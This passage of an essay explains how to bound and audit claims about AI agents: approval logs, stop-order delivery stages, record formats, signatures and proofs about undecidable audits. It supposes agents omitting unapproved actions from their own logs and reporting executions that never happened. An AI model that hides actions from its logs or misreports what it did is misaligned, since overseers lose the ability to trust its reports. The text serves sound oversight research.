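# Bounded claims in AI assurance: saying no more than the evidence supports

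## What a bounded assurance claim is

An assurance claim is a statement about a system, made for other people to rely on. For example, a firm whose AI program sends out its documents might tell clients that "a person approves every external email". This is hard to check because it doesn't specify whether a click in a chat window counts as approval, whether one approval can cover ten emails, which months are covered, or whose records would settle the matter. A bounded claim specifies its subject, version, scope, period and evidence, and asserts nothing beyond them.

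The example comes from *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026), a preprint of a book chapter by Zhao and colleagues, who invented the firm and its records for teaching. The chapter also describes a gap in the law. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow the automatic recording of events, but it does not specify which records would settle a given claim. The duties start on 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. A firm could log everything the Act requires and still be unable to answer the client's question about the emails.

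A *claim* is an assertion that somebody may challenge, and *evidence* is whatever facts its maker can produce in reply. *Assurance* means giving justified confidence in a stated claim about a system to someone who relies on that system. The word is also used more loosely. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) contrasts assurance, as a claim about expected behaviour, with evidence of actual behaviour. Auditors treat evidence as part of assurance. An Indian standard on sustainability reports, which TaxGuru reproduces, defines an assurance engagement as one in which a practitioner seeks "sufficient appropriate evidence" for a conclusion that will raise the confidence of its intended users.

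An *agent* is a language model with access to tools, so it can send an email or edit a file as well as write text. The *harness* is the software that runs the model, calls the tools for it and usually writes the *log*, a dated list of what happened. The log therefore tends to come from the system being assessed.

### Four things to fix in advance

Zhao and colleagues call a claim about an agent auditable when its maker has specified four things before anyone reaches a verdict:

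1. the policy that the agent had to follow, and its version;
2. the actions and the period that the claim covers;
3. the records that the check requires, which an auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each of them;
4. the decision rule, which fixes what findings lead to what verdict.

The firm's sentence mentions a kind of action, external emails, but gives no dates, policy, records or rule. The rewritten claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an outside address in March 2026 met version 3 of the firm's policy P-7. Before the agent sends such an email, P-7 requires a signed-in person to approve a *grant*, a permission that names the recipient and the attached file. A separate authorization server issues the grant. The auditor needs three logs, one each from the agent, the authorization server and the mail gateway.

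This weaker version no longer covers emails without attachments, and it allows one approval to cover a batch. A client who took the original to mean that someone reads every email before it is sent can see that the firm doesn't claim that.

The requirement to name writers is the least familiar item on the list and the most important. If an agent logs that a person approved an email, the agent is recording its own permission. Whether to trust that entry depends on who wrote it and who could have changed it afterwards, and more detail in the entry can't establish either.

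"Our agent is safe" fails on all four counts. It doesn't specify a safety policy, the actions covered or the period. Logs don't record safety directly, and nobody has agreed what finding would count against the claim. Two auditors could therefore read identical records and reach different verdicts without either making a mistake. An evaluator may still examine the agent against her own safety criteria, but the firm's claim then contributes nothing to the test. *Purpose of Evaluation* (2024), from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, lists evaluations of that type alongside claim validation, which checks whether a system performs "as claimed with the stated limitations".

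### Three verdicts

According to NTIA, one advantage of claim validation is that it lends itself to binary findings. Zhao and colleagues' rule allows three possible findings for claims of the form "every action in scope met the policy".

Such a claim is *contradicted* when the required records show that at least one authenticated action within its scope broke the policy. If the breach is that something was missing, such as a grant that nobody issued, the record that should contain it must be complete for the period. The claim is *supported* when there is evidence that the records captured every action in scope, and all of those actions conform to the policy. Otherwise it is *undecidable*, and the auditor must name the missing record. A single bad email can therefore contradict the March claim, while supporting it requires accounting for every email in scope. None of these verdicts establishes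 what the approver understood or who is legally responsible.

An audit that ends in "undecidable" can still produce useful findings. Suppose the firm has lost an hour of the authorization server's log, and the auditor finds no grant for an email from that hour. Reporting a violation would be an error, because the grant may have existed and been lost with the log, and reporting compliance would be a guess. The auditor has still established that these records are not enough to decide the claim, and which record would have been. The operator learns from this what to keep next time, and the client learns that the firm had no adequate basis for the claim when it published it. Zhao and colleagues also want the lost log reported as a record-keeping fault, separately from the verdict on the claim.

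One objection is that the third verdict, undecidable, protects careless operators, since those who keep no logs can never be contradicted. Zhao and colleagues leave whether missing records should ever count as a violation as a discussion question. The better answer seems to lie in how people use the verdict. A buyer can refuse to sign a contract on an undecidable claim, and a regulator can put the burden of proof on the operator, without either treating an empty log as proof of misconduct.

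### False claims and unsupported ones

Suppose three firms each make the March claim. At the first, a person approved all forty emails, but the firm has lost the approval log for the last week. The second firm has lost the same week's log, and its agent sent one email that week without approval. The third firm has a complete log, in which one email has no approval. The first firm's claim is true and the other two are false, but an auditor can contradict only the third. The first two firms may hand over identical records, and both have claimed more than those records support.

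An overclaim is a statement stronger than its evidence, whether or not it happens to be true. *RIGOURATE* (2026), a preprint about exaggeration in scientific papers, defines overclaiming similarly, by comparing the wording of a claim with the paper's own evidence. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026), also a preprint, adds that evidence may justify a claim until stronger evidence requires its withdrawal. A claim's support, unlike its truth, depends on the evidence available at the time. A firm should therefore withdraw a false claim, but it can fix an unsupported one by finding more records or claiming less.

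Claims exceed their evidence in a few regular ways. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a preprint that compares medical statements by language models with the passages quoted in support, sorts these into four types. A statement may raise the certainty of its source, so that "may" becomes "should", widen the population, turn an association into a cause, or add a point the source does not contain. The preprint does not count the last type as exaggeration, because a statement can only overstate what the source does contain. All four types also occur in claims about agents. "The agent usually asks first" becomes "the agent always asks first". A finding about emails with attachments becomes a claim about all emails. "We have had no leaks since we introduced approvals" becomes "approvals prevent leaks". A logged click becomes a claim that the person understood what she was sending, although the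 log contains nothing about her understanding.

### The claim ceiling

*RAGWarrant* (Krueger, Krause and Pocquette, 2026) uses the term "claim ceiling" for the strongest claim that a body of evidence can support. The preprint describes open-source software for teams that run retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems, in which a language model looks up documents before it answers. When someone proposes a cheaper or faster configuration, the software determines whether the evidence justifies the change. Each test run belongs to an evidence class, and each class has a ceiling that the team's claims may not exceed.

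| Evidence class | A claim it permits | A claim it does not permit |
|---|---|---|
| Fixture or smoke test, on prepared data | The software runs and its output files validate | Better quality |
| Development run | A promising signal | A confirmatory or production claim |
| Public confirmatory run, on held-out data with frozen settings | A bounded signal on this collection of documents | Universal generalization |
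| Analysis derived from frozen observations | A derived comparison of operating burden | Independent replication |
| Local generative run, with a fixed model and scored answers | Bounded local validation | Validation by people or on a platform |
| Human evaluation, with completed blind annotations | A human-adjudicated result | A production outcome |
| Platform-native run | A benchmark executed on that platform | Certification by the vendor |
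| Production, with monitored outcomes | Evidence in the declared environment | A general guarantee of safety |

The last row bears on "our agent is safe". Even monitored results from live use stop short of that sentence.

Krueger and colleagues applied the ceiling to their own results. On 12 test questions, one configuration reduced calls and delay while keeping the quality of the generated answers. The reduction did not recur in three repeats or with two other models, so they report the first result as a bounded favourable slice and do not claim a stable gain. In another case, an audit found that a confidence interval had zero width because the data repeated one aggregate difference instead of measuring each query, not because the result was extremely precise. They kept that result on file and downgraded it.

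Their software also distinguishes between grounds for refusing a change. REJECT means the evidence favours the existing configuration. BLOCK means nobody can safely evaluate the candidate, for instance because the origin of the data is unknown. INCONCLUSIVE means the evidence is usable but doesn't settle the question. Zhao's "undecidable" would cover both BLOCK and INCONCLUSIVE, but neither scheme records a missing answer as "no".

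A single ladder of evidence may have limited use. *The Calibration Turn* argues that one body of evidence is stronger than another only relative to a claim. This seems right. A complete gateway log for March supports the email claim better than any number of blind ratings of the agent's prose, but it provides no support for a claim about the prose. Krueger and colleagues' table is not a strict ranking either. It lists analyses of frozen observations below confirmatory runs, although the text treats them as weaker than independently collected data. Three people in an independent project also set the ceilings by judgement, and other teams might set them differently.

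Two further preprints include the limit in each claim. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) divides a claim into six parts: the event, the property asserted of it, the mechanism that supports the assertion, the assumptions, the limitation, and the threat that the claim addresses. In its example, a record of a human approval and a digital fingerprint held by an outside party can together support the claim that the record still matches the fingerprint and that the fingerprint existed by a certain time, but not that the approver read the email. In *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026), weaker methods can confirm a claim but not refute it, and the certificate is then marked SUPPORTED, a grade below VERIFIED. Zhao and colleagues use "supported" for their highest verdict, so readers comparing reports need to check which vocabulary each one follows.

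"Claim ceiling" is a recent phrase, not a standard term. Krueger and colleagues may not have been the first to use it. Cortex, a software library that appears to be somewhat older, limits what can be claimed from a piece of evidence according to whether an agent observed it, inferred it, simulated it or took it from someone's assertion. ClaudSkills' *OZM Claim Ceiling*, an instruction file for AI agents, uses the phrase for a similar practice. AGILAB's *Evidence Claims Policy* doesn't use the phrase, but it pairs each permitted public statement with the file that must exist first. All three are internal rules of individual software projects.

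### Toulmin and the auditors

The idea is much older than the phrase. In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), Stephen Toulmin asked what a speaker owes to someone who challenges an assertion. If the challenger asks "What have you got to go on?", the speaker answers with *data*, or grounds. The challenger may accept these and still ask "How do you get there?" The speaker then needs a *warrant* rather than more facts. A warrant is a general rule that licenses the step from grounds to claim.

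*The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence* (Verheij, 2009) sets out Toulmin's best-known example. Harry was born in Bermuda (the *datum*), so presumably he is a British subject (the *claim*). The *warrant* is that a man born in Bermuda will generally be a British subject, and the *backing* is that certain statutes make this so. The word "presumably" is the *qualifier*, which shows how strongly the warrant supports the claim. The *rebuttal* lists the exceptions: Harry's parents may have been aliens, or he may have become an American.

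Toulmin remarked that people appeal to their data explicitly and to their warrants implicitly. Much of the trouble with assurance statements comes from these implicit warrants. The firm can point to a grant in the server's log under an employee's account. To conclude that "a person approved this email", it also needs a rule that an approval recorded for a signed-in account is the account holder's, provided the server that records it is outside the control of the agent and its team. A rebuttal would be that a colleague gave the approval at the employee's unlocked computer. Zhao and colleagues state the rule openly as an assumption of their model, and they do not extend it to a confirmation that only the agent's own interface has logged. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI, makes the same point about benchmarks in a guide for policymakers, which asks what somebody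 claims, what they tested, and what evidence connects the two. Answering the third question requires stating the warrant.

The model can also lead writers to strengthen a claim. Alspaugh, in *Toulmin's Structure of Arguments*, a teaching page, advises writers to keep revising until they have the broadest and most exact claim they can argue for convincingly. For example, a firm that has complete records for March but says only that it has "an approval process" tells its clients less than it knows.

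Toulmin held, as Verheij stresses, that the standards for judging arguments vary from field to field. For assurance, accountants have written many of those standards down. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) publishes *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the international standard for assurance on matters other than historical financial information. It remains current, with narrow amendments from the IAASB (2026) for engagements that begin on or after 15 December 2026. Before accepting an engagement under the standard, a practitioner must establish that certain preconditions hold. *SAAEPS 1* (2018), from South Africa's audit regulator, IRBA, explains three of them. The subject matter must be appropriate, the criteria must be suitable, and the engagement must have a rational purpose. The practitioner must also expect to obtain the evidence needed to support a conclusion.

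Zhao and colleagues built their definition on this pattern. The policy and its version serve as the criteria, the actions and period as the subject matter, and the records as the evidence. They leave out materiality (how large an error must be to matter), sampling and auditor independence, and they do not present their verdicts as professional assurance opinions. They have not yet tested the method.

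A bounded claim also needs a rational purpose, which none of the four elements covers. Chartered Accountants Worldwide's *The New Rational Purpose Requirement* cites academic research which found that assurance providers were wary of pressing clients to widen an unrepresentative scope, because the client might switch to a less scrupulous provider. The rational purpose precondition requires the practitioner to consider, before starting work, whether the scope serves a rational purpose. Without it, a firm could limit its claim to the one afternoon in March for which every approval is on file. That claim would be auditable and supported by evidence, but it would be no use to the client.

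## The stages inside "the agent complied"

An operator who reports that "the agent complied" usually asserts at least five things: a rule was in force, the instruction reached the agent, the agent's action matched it, the intended effect followed, and all this happened every time. Often the operator also implies that the instruction caused the action.

Suppose that in April nobody asks the firm's agent to email a file to an outside address. The approval policy, P-7, never applies that month, so the log contains no breaches. An agent that ignored P-7 would leave the same log. Readers need to know how often the policy applied to interpret the result, so "no breaches in forty emails" is a much better report than "no breaches". Even forty compliant emails don't show that the policy caused the compliance. The agent may request approval because its harness opens an approval window before every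 email, and it might keep doing so if the firm deleted P-7. To find out whether the policy made a difference, someone would have to run the agent without it and compare the results.

Zhao and colleagues list evidence relevant to two of these assertions. To check that the documented controls were the ones running, an auditor compares the versions named in the run record, including the approval gate's, with the versions in force. To check "every time", the auditor matches the agent's log against an independent record that every relevant action must reach, looking for entries missing from either one. This check still cannot rule out an action that bypassed every recorded path. Arrival, action and effect are successive steps, and a different party may witness each one.

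### Seven facts about one instruction

*Evidence Requirements for Agent Control Delivery and Outcome Reconciliation* (Abak, 2026) is an Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes technical standards for the internet. It covers *control instructions*, such as stop, suspend, revoke or cancel, which restrict an agent that is already running. It distinguishes seven facts about an instruction and an *enforcement point*, the component that can apply or refuse it.

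| Fact | Who can record it | Why the next fact does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Somebody, or a policy component, decided on the control | The component that decided | A decision may never become an instruction |
| 2. The issuer built and emitted the instruction | The issuer | The message may still sit inside the issuer's own system |
| 3. The instruction crossed the last boundary that the issuer controls | The issuer, at that boundary | Crossing it does not settle which enforcement points had to get the message |
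| 4. The targeting rule names this enforcement point as a required recipient | Whoever applies the rule, before looking at any receipts | A place on the list does not deliver the message |
| 5. The enforcement point received the instruction and matched its identifier and content | The enforcement point, or an observer tied to it | It may refuse the instruction or fail to apply it |
| 6. The enforcement point applied or refused it | The enforcement point | Its report concerns its own conduct, and the task may continue by another route |
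| 7. An observer saw the intended effect | An observer, who must be independent of issuer and enforcement point if the operator claims corroboration | The effect may have had another cause |

Under Abak, a message in the issuer's own queue does not count as dispatched. A message broker's reply of "accepted" is evidence about the broker, not about the agent behind it. It also requires that an enforcement point be able to report at least four outcomes: APPLIED, REFUSED, NO_EFFECT (it processed the instruction and nothing changed) and UNKNOWN. "Effect" means a change in the running system, such as a task no longer calling tools. An observation of an effect must name the condition, the observer's method and the period.

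Existing protocols show how easily software can report one step as another. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting language models to tools, lets a client cancel a request with a "fire and forget" notice. Under its draft specification, a server may ignore the notice if it doesn't recognise the request, has already finished it or cannot cancel it. Yet in the protocol's Ruby software, a program that cancels a request over the web gets a "cancelled" error whatever order the messages travel in. That error shows only that the caller has stopped waiting. Logging it as "the tool stopped" skips the stages of receipt, enforcement and effect.

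The Agent Client Protocol, which connects code editors to coding agents, gives the sender more evidence. The receiver answers a cancelled request with either its normal response or one that marks the cancellation, so the sender has the receiver's report but still no outside observation. Google Cloud's *Method* page on cancelling an agent's task advises callers to expect no more updates about the task if the agent supports cancellation, but a broken connection would also stop the updates.

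Software between the sender and the reader can also erase a distinction that both ends preserved. If a gateway turns "refused", "deferred" and "timed out" into the single label "failed", a signature on the gateway's record protects that label but can't restore the original.

### Four types of record

The preprint *AIREP* (Abak, 2026) proposes a record format that keeps the stages separate. The format applies to any decision by software that governs an AI system, not only to control instructions. Such decisions include releasing an output, blocking it, passing it to a person or killing a process.

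The governing component writes a *Decision* record, which establishes at most that the component reported a decision about a given input and named a policy as its basis. It does not establish that anyone sent an instruction. The format doesn't require an exact copy of the policy version in force, so an auditor may be unable to tell later whether the decision followed from the policy.

A *Control* record concerns the instruction itself. The issuer can report that it sent the instruction, and the receiver can report receiving it, but the issuer's report is not evidence of what the receiver got. Receipt also does not establish that anything acted on the instruction.

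An *Execution* record lists what the executor attempted, marked as executed, failed or suppressed. It doesn't establish the result either, because a mail program may correctly record "send" as executed for an email that the gateway then discards.

An *Effect* record describes what an observer saw after one execution. It must specify whether the observer is the executor itself, an independent party, or a party whose relation to the executor is unknown. An executor's check of its own work is some evidence, but recording it separately doesn't make it independent. Even an independent observation doesn't show whether the decision was right, since all four records may be in order when somebody has stopped the wrong task.

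None of the four types lists who should have received the instruction. Without such a list, Abak's software for comparing records marks total coverage as not evaluated, no matter how many complete sets of records it has.

### Comparing the approved action with the executed one

"The action matched the instruction" needs a check of its own, because an agent with permission for one action may perform a similar one. AIREP makes this check with *digests*. A digest is a short fingerprint that software computes from data, and any change to the data will in practice change the digest. The Control record contains a digest of the authorized action, D_auth, and the Execution record contains a digest of the executed action, D_exec. The check is whether

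D_auth = D_exec.

*Attestation-Bound Execution Finality for AI Accelerators and Confidential Workloads* (Das, 2026) gives an example of what such a check should catch. A program authorized to transfer 100 to account A instead tries to transfer 100,000 to account B. Checks on its identity and on the hardware and software it runs on would pass, because none of these has changed, but the digests of the two transfers would differ.

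A mismatch shows that the records describe different actions. An executor that did nothing could still copy the authorized digest into its report, so a match does not prove that the authorized action took place. If either record is missing, no comparison takes place, and Abak does not count that as a match.

A digest also covers only the details included in it. Schrock (2026), in *The Action Evidence Boundary for Consequential Agent Effects*, another Internet-Draft, warns about details that can change between approval and execution, such as exchange rates, default settings and the latest version of a code branch. Suppose a person approves "deploy the main branch" at noon, a colleague changes the branch, and the agent deploys it at one o'clock. A digest of the command's text would still match, although the approver never saw the code that went live. Schrock therefore requires the executor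 to include every field that could alter the consequence and to freeze the action before authorizing it.

### What signatures and witnesses add

AIREP grades the origin of each record separately from its stage. The lowest class, *AIREP-Core*, means the record has the right structure and its digest matches its contents. A forger could meet that standard by inventing a whole consistent history.

*AIREP-Authenticated* also requires a signature from a key that the person checking the record has already accepted as the producer's, so declaring a key in the record is not enough. If the checker's current information lists the key as revoked, the record drops back to Core.

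*AIREP-Witnessed* adds an outside witness. Each record contains the digest of the one before it, which links the records into a chain, and the witness signs the latest digest, the chain's length and the time. If the producer later deletes the last twenty records, the chain no longer matches the witness's statement. The checker needs grounds beyond a separate key to accept the witness as independent of the producer, since one person can hold several keys. A dishonest witness could still sign two conflicting versions of the chain.

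These classes concern integrity and origin, and none of them establishes that a record is true or that the log is complete. If a worker signs "executed" after doing nothing, the record is Authenticated but false, and a witness may then help prove that nobody has removed it. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* warns more generally that a signature does not establish authorization and that an outside anchor does not establish that the log captured every event.

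It also matters whom the signature protects against. In *AGTP-LOG* (2026), an Internet-Draft on logs for agents, the platform that operates the log signs the entries, so the agent cannot forge its own history. But an operator who runs both the agent and the platform could still forge it. In one of Abak's test programs, the enforcement-side record includes a declaration that the controlled system can write to it, so he treats the record as corroboration, not proof.

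### When a record is missing

The issuer of a stop order cannot infer from a worker's silence what happened at the worker's end. The possible explanations Abak lists include non-delivery (a worker cannot report an order that never arrived), late delivery, late export of the record, a failed observer, lost storage, disagreeing clocks, mismatched identifiers and deliberate suppression.

AIREP's comparison of records therefore has five possible results. SATISFIED means the condition holds on the evidence supplied, and FAILURE means the evidence shows it does not. The other three are MISSING, NOT_EVALUATED (an earlier problem prevents the check) and INDETERMINATE (the evidence fits more than one outcome). A single FAILURE makes the overall result FAILURE. Otherwise, any of these three makes it INCOMPLETE. Zhao and colleagues' "undecidable" would cover all three.

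Recording that a deadline passed without an acknowledgement is better than recording nothing. The record is evidence of what the person keeping watch had seen by a stated time, though the worker may still have received the order.

Timeouts are dangerous because a program may treat one as a failure and repeat an action that has already succeeded. Under Schrock's rules, an action counts as "failed" only if authoritative evidence shows that its effect did not occur, and a timeout alone leaves the result indeterminate. The executor may not try again until records from the bank, or whoever else carried out the action, show what happened. *From Proposal to Verified Effect* (2026), a preprint about an agent harness called Praxa, adds that this evidence must come through a route that does more than repeat the original response.

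In *ADF-EA*, a preprint from Huawei, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested software that controls simulated devices under 17 conditions, most with a built-in fault such as a stale reading or an ambiguous response. One method, which only passed commands on to the devices, accepted a task as complete in two runs where the goal was unmet and in three more where the goal was met but the evidence did not establish it. The team's own system made neither error. But the team chose the faults, wrote the versions of the rival methods it tested and ran each condition once, so the counts show that such errors can happen but don't measure how often.

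In three other simulated runs, an agent successfully put an object into a container, but the simulator withheld the evidence of success. Li and colleagues' system blocked every attempt to repeat the action, and the agents stopped with their tasks unfinished. A report that the placement had failed would have been false, and the system had no basis for reporting success. Li and colleagues also prove that when success and failure look identical, no controller can guarantee all three of truthful claims, no duplicate actions and eventual completion.

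Abak forbids treating an unacknowledged safety instruction as delivered and advises operators to decide beforehand whether to retry, escalate or alert a person. The right response depends on the instruction, because repeating a stop order will usually do little harm but repeating a payment may do a lot.

### A stop order to four workers

Suppose that at 14:00 an operator orders four workers, copies of an agent on separate machines, to stop a task. An auditor collects the records at 15:00. The governing component has a decision record, and the issuer has four dispatch records, one each for A, B, C and D. A, B and C have recorded receipt. A and B have reported that they applied the order. An independent monitor tracked A's tool calls from 14:05 to 14:35 and detected none.

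| Stage | Strongest permissible sentence | A sentence that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | The governing component recorded a decision to stop the task on A, B, C and D. | The operator stopped the task. |
| Dispatch | The issuer recorded sending the order to all four workers. | All four workers got the order. |
| Receipt | A, B and C reported receiving the order, and delivery to D was unconfirmed at 15:00. | D did not receive the order. |
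| Execution | A and B reported applying the order, and the outcomes at C and D are unknown. | C ignored the order. |
| Effect | The monitor saw no tool calls from A between 14:05 and 14:35. | The workers stopped. |

Abak would have the auditor count *delivery obligations*, one for each pair of an instruction and a required recipient. Let I be the set of instructions and T_i the required recipients of instruction i. The set of obligations is then

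O = {(i, t) : i in I and t in T_i}.

Each obligation belongs to exactly one class, so the classes must add up to the total:

|O| = N_confirmed + N_explicit failure + N_unconfirmed + N_substitution + N_conflict + N_invalid + N_indeterminate.

"Substitution" means the issuer and the receiver recorded different contents for the same instruction. For the stop order, the sum is 4 = 3 + 0 + 1 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0.

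Counting this way keeps a duplicate receipt from hiding a missing one. If B sends its receipt twice, the auditor has four receipts for four dispatches, and comparing the totals would suggest full delivery. Abak requires a separate count of the receivers' records, |R| = N_matched + N_orphan + N_duplicate + N_invalid, where an orphan matches no obligation. Here, 4 = 3 + 0 + 1 + 0, and D remains unconfirmed.

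The auditor must also settle the list of required workers before looking at the receipts. Otherwise the operator could define the required workers as the three that answered. The list can be empty, as when somebody orders every worker on a project to stop and the project has none. Such an order creates no obligations and would not appear in the first sum, so Abak requires a second sum, in which the instructions with obligations and those without add up to |I|. The firm's empty log for April must be accounted for in the same way.

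The overall result for the stop order is INCONCLUSIVE. PASS requires every obligation to meet the conditions for success, and FAIL requires positive evidence of a failure, which D's silence does not provide. Separately, the auditor marks the claim "all four workers received the order" as NOT_SUPPORTED. If D's receipt then turns up at 15:20, the auditor may state in a new report that all four workers reported receipt, and should keep the earlier report on file with its 15:00 cutoff. "Every copy of the agent received the order" is a broader claim, because there may be a fifth worker that nobody listed. If only the operator's word supports the list, the claim can be at most CONDITIONALLY_SUPPORTED, and the auditor must name the missing condition in the report.

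The report should list work already under way separately. If an email from A passed the mail gateway at 13:59, the stop order did not undo it, and A's quiet half hour is not evidence about that email. If the email had left A but not yet passed the gateway, the gateway could still refuse it, and the report should then record both the sending and the refusal.

The monitor's observation also doesn't establish why A was idle. A may have finished its work at 13:55. If a record showed that A still had jobs waiting at 14:00, the idle half hour would be better evidence that the order worked, although a crash would also explain it.

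### How doubt adds up along the chain

Suppose an auditor wants to state that worker A was sent the order, received it, applied it and stopped. She judges that each of these four links holds with probability at least 0.95, so each fails with probability at most 0.05. The probability that at least one fails cannot exceed the sum of the separate probabilities, which is at most 0.20. Therefore

P(all four hold) ≥ 1 − 4 × 0.05 = 0.80.

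This bound holds however the failures are related. If the links are independent and each holds with probability exactly 0.95, all four hold with probability 0.95⁴, or about 0.81. Multiplying also works without independence if each 0.95 is the probability that a link holds given that the earlier ones did. If the links only fail together, the probability that all four hold is 0.95.

The sentence "all four workers stopped" depends on a chain of sixteen links. If each link holds with probability 0.95, the probability that the whole chain holds is at least 0.20, or about 0.44 if the links are independent. Guaranteeing 0.95 for a single worker's chain without assuming independence would require 0.9875 at each link. The 0.95 per link is illustrative because neither of Abak's documents gives measured rates.

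### Who has tested these ideas

Abak is the sole author of both documents. The IETF announced the current revision of his draft on 4 September (IETF *I-D Action*, 2026) but has not endorsed the draft. Internet-Drafts expire after six months, and the IETF asks people to cite them only as work in progress. AIREP is also experimental.

Abak's own release test of AIREP ran 54 commands, and all succeeded. He also applied the format to the approval system of Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, in eleven synthetic scenarios. These included a person's refusal, an action that was dispatched but not executed, and an executed action that differed from the authorized one. Such tests show that the software does what its author intended, but they cannot show that a working deployment would produce true or complete records.

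Joel Hillier of Certisyn wrote his own program to verify version 0.2 records, and its results matched the expected ones in 17 of 18 rows. In the remaining row, the expected result in the test package was a passed signature check. Hillier's program had already found that the signer's key was revoked, so it never ran the check and reported NOT_EVALUATED. Abak's published record of outside tests attributes the disagreement to an error in the package. If so, the package listed a pass for a check that did not run, which is the sort of mistake AIREP should prevent. The package also contained the expected answers, so the test was not blind.

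Emek Can Doğru, another outsider, wrote a program that produces AIREP records, and both of Abak's reference verifiers accepted its output the first time. But the program follows version 0.1.2, and nobody has yet shown that a producer and a verifier both written by outsiders work together on the same version.

Other drafts separate the same stages. Schrock writes, "Authorization is not execution." His *EP Architecture* (2026) treats a valid signature, a current credential, a satisfied evidence requirement and an observed effect as different facts. The 2026 draft on an *evidence* family of records separates permission to act from the record of what the agent then did, and its verdicts are VALID, INVALID and UNVERIFIABLE. Das distinguishes the identity of a program, trust in its environment, its authority for a given action, and a last check at the point where the action would take effect. He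 aims to prevent unauthorized effects as well as document them, but prevention can work only on paths that pass through that check. An administrator's direct access to a database, for example, would bypass it.

This agreement is weaker support than the number of documents suggests. Abak thanks both Schrock and Doğru for reviews, and Schrock also for contributing a test case. Schrock describes his software tests as the work of one team and not as independent evidence. The distinction between the stages follows from the fact that people and programs can send messages that never arrive, so it doesn't depend on these tests. The tests are relevant to whether this particular format records the stages reliably.

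### The objection from cost

Abak's draft requires independent observation and a complete list of recipients only where a claim depends on them, and one record may cover several facts. An operator therefore doesn't have to pay for four kinds of record and an outside observer for every action. An operator who has only dispatch records can publish the dispatch sentence, and needs more evidence only to claim more.

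Evidence can also save work. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, their system sent 53 commands to the simulated devices, while the method that simply passed commands on sent 63, often repeating actions without good reason. That comparison doesn't include the effort of writing rules for each device. Another drawback is that the system left the three container tasks unfinished, holding back the remaining work even though the first part had succeeded.

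The objection is stronger for large deployments. Abak did not measure AIREP's speed, its storage needs, the resources needed to compare records at scale or how easily operators can use it, so nobody can yet say what full records would cost a busy firm. Full records can also reduce privacy. Identifiers that stay the same across systems let others trace people's activity, and an outsider may recover short or predictable content from its digest by guessing.

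It probably makes sense to pay for extra evidence where a false claim would do the most harm. A firm that sends thousands of routine emails could rely on its gateway's log and claim only what the log supports. For stop orders and large payments, it has good reason to pay for an independent observer.

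## Proofs about what records can settle

An auditor cannot settle some claims by reading the records, however carefully, because the records would look the same whether the claim was true or false. Zhao and colleagues prove several results of this kind for claims of the form "every action in scope met the policy". The proofs are short, and most of the argument is in the assumptions about who writes the records and how each writer can go wrong.

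### The model

The *audited party* is the agent together with the team that runs it. It writes its own records and may sign them. It may leave actions out of its records, but it never invents any.

An *independent writer* is one that the audited party does not control. It accurately records whatever passes through it, and the audited party cannot alter or forge its records. If it records an approval under a signed-in account, the account's holder gave that approval. The firm has two independent writers, the mail gateway and the authorization server. A record is *complete* if it contains every event of its kind from the period it covers.

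A *world* is one possible history of the period, including its records, that fits these assumptions. A *rule* takes records and returns one of the three verdicts. It is *sound* if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when the claim is false. A sound rule is not necessarily useful, since a rule that always returns "undecidable" is sound.

"Independent" has a narrow meaning here. In the firm with the document agent, the identity team exports the server's log and the IT department exports the gateway's, so all three logs come from inside the firm. They are enough for a client who distrusts only the agent's team, but one who distrusts the whole firm needs a record from outside it.

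### Two histories with the same records

The central lemma is that if a sound rule reads the same records in two worlds, and the claim is true in one and false in the other, the rule must return "undecidable" in both. Let f be the rule, w₁ the world where the claim is true, w₂ the world where it is false, and R(w) the records that f reads in world w.

1. The records are the same, so R(w₁) = R(w₂).
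2. The rule has nothing else to go on, so f(R(w₁)) = f(R(w₂)). It returns one verdict for both worlds.
3. "Supported" would be wrong in w₂, and "contradicted" would be wrong in w₁.
4. A sound rule can therefore return neither, which leaves "undecidable".

For example, suppose an agent sends emails *a* and *b*, each with a valid grant, and logs both. In another world it also sends *c* without a grant and leaves *c* out of its log. The agent's log lists only *a* and *b* in both worlds. A more experienced auditor could not do better with that log, because the proof holds however the rule works. Any auditor would need a record that differs between the two worlds. The gateway's log would contain *c* only in the second, and a complete log from the authorization server would then show that *c* had no grant.

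An auditor who finds the second history far-fetched can still say so and give her reasons. But given the lemma, she can't claim that the records establish her judgement.

This reasoning predates AI agents. *Formal Design of Asynchronous Fault Detection and Identification Components* (2015) deals with software that infers hidden faults in a machine from the signals it can observe. Whenever such software is uncertain, there are two possible histories of the machine that would produce the same observable signals, and only one of them has the property the software is checking for.

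A complete and accurate log can still fail the test if it doesn't record the relevant facts. The technical report *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) gives the example of two agents in one organisation. One is allowed to read confidential documents about a deal, and the other is allowed to send messages to a trading desk. A log of both agents shows two permitted actions, but not whether anything from the documents reached the message, which is what a regulator would want to know. To show that, the log would have to record that the documents were confidential, that the desk must not receive them, and where the message's contents came from.

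Leaving out one field can have the same effect. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), the preprint from which Zhao and colleagues developed their chapter, proves that if every relevant entry lacks a field that a policy depends on, the log cannot show whether the policy was followed, however many events it lists. An IETF draft on identity management for AI lists seven minimum fields for audit records. Zhao and colleagues observe that these fields include the requested action but not details such as an email's recipient. A log with only these fields could not show whether an email stayed within the permission granted for it.

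### One exception refutes the claim

Refuting a universal claim takes comparatively little. Suppose that the policy requires a grant for every action in scope, that the records show one such action, and that a grant log which is complete for the relevant period contains no grant covering it. "Contradicted" is then correct in every world with these records:

1. The action took place, because in this model nobody records an action that did not happen.
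2. If the server had issued a grant for it, the complete log would contain that grant, and the audited party could not have removed it.
3. The action therefore had no grant, and the claim is false.

It doesn't matter how many other records are missing. But the relevant period can begin before the email was sent, because Policy P-7 allows a person to approve a batch of emails in advance. The grant log must be complete for the whole time in which somebody could have issued a grant covering the email. If the log is missing even one hour of that time, a valid grant may have been issued in that hour.

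### What support requires

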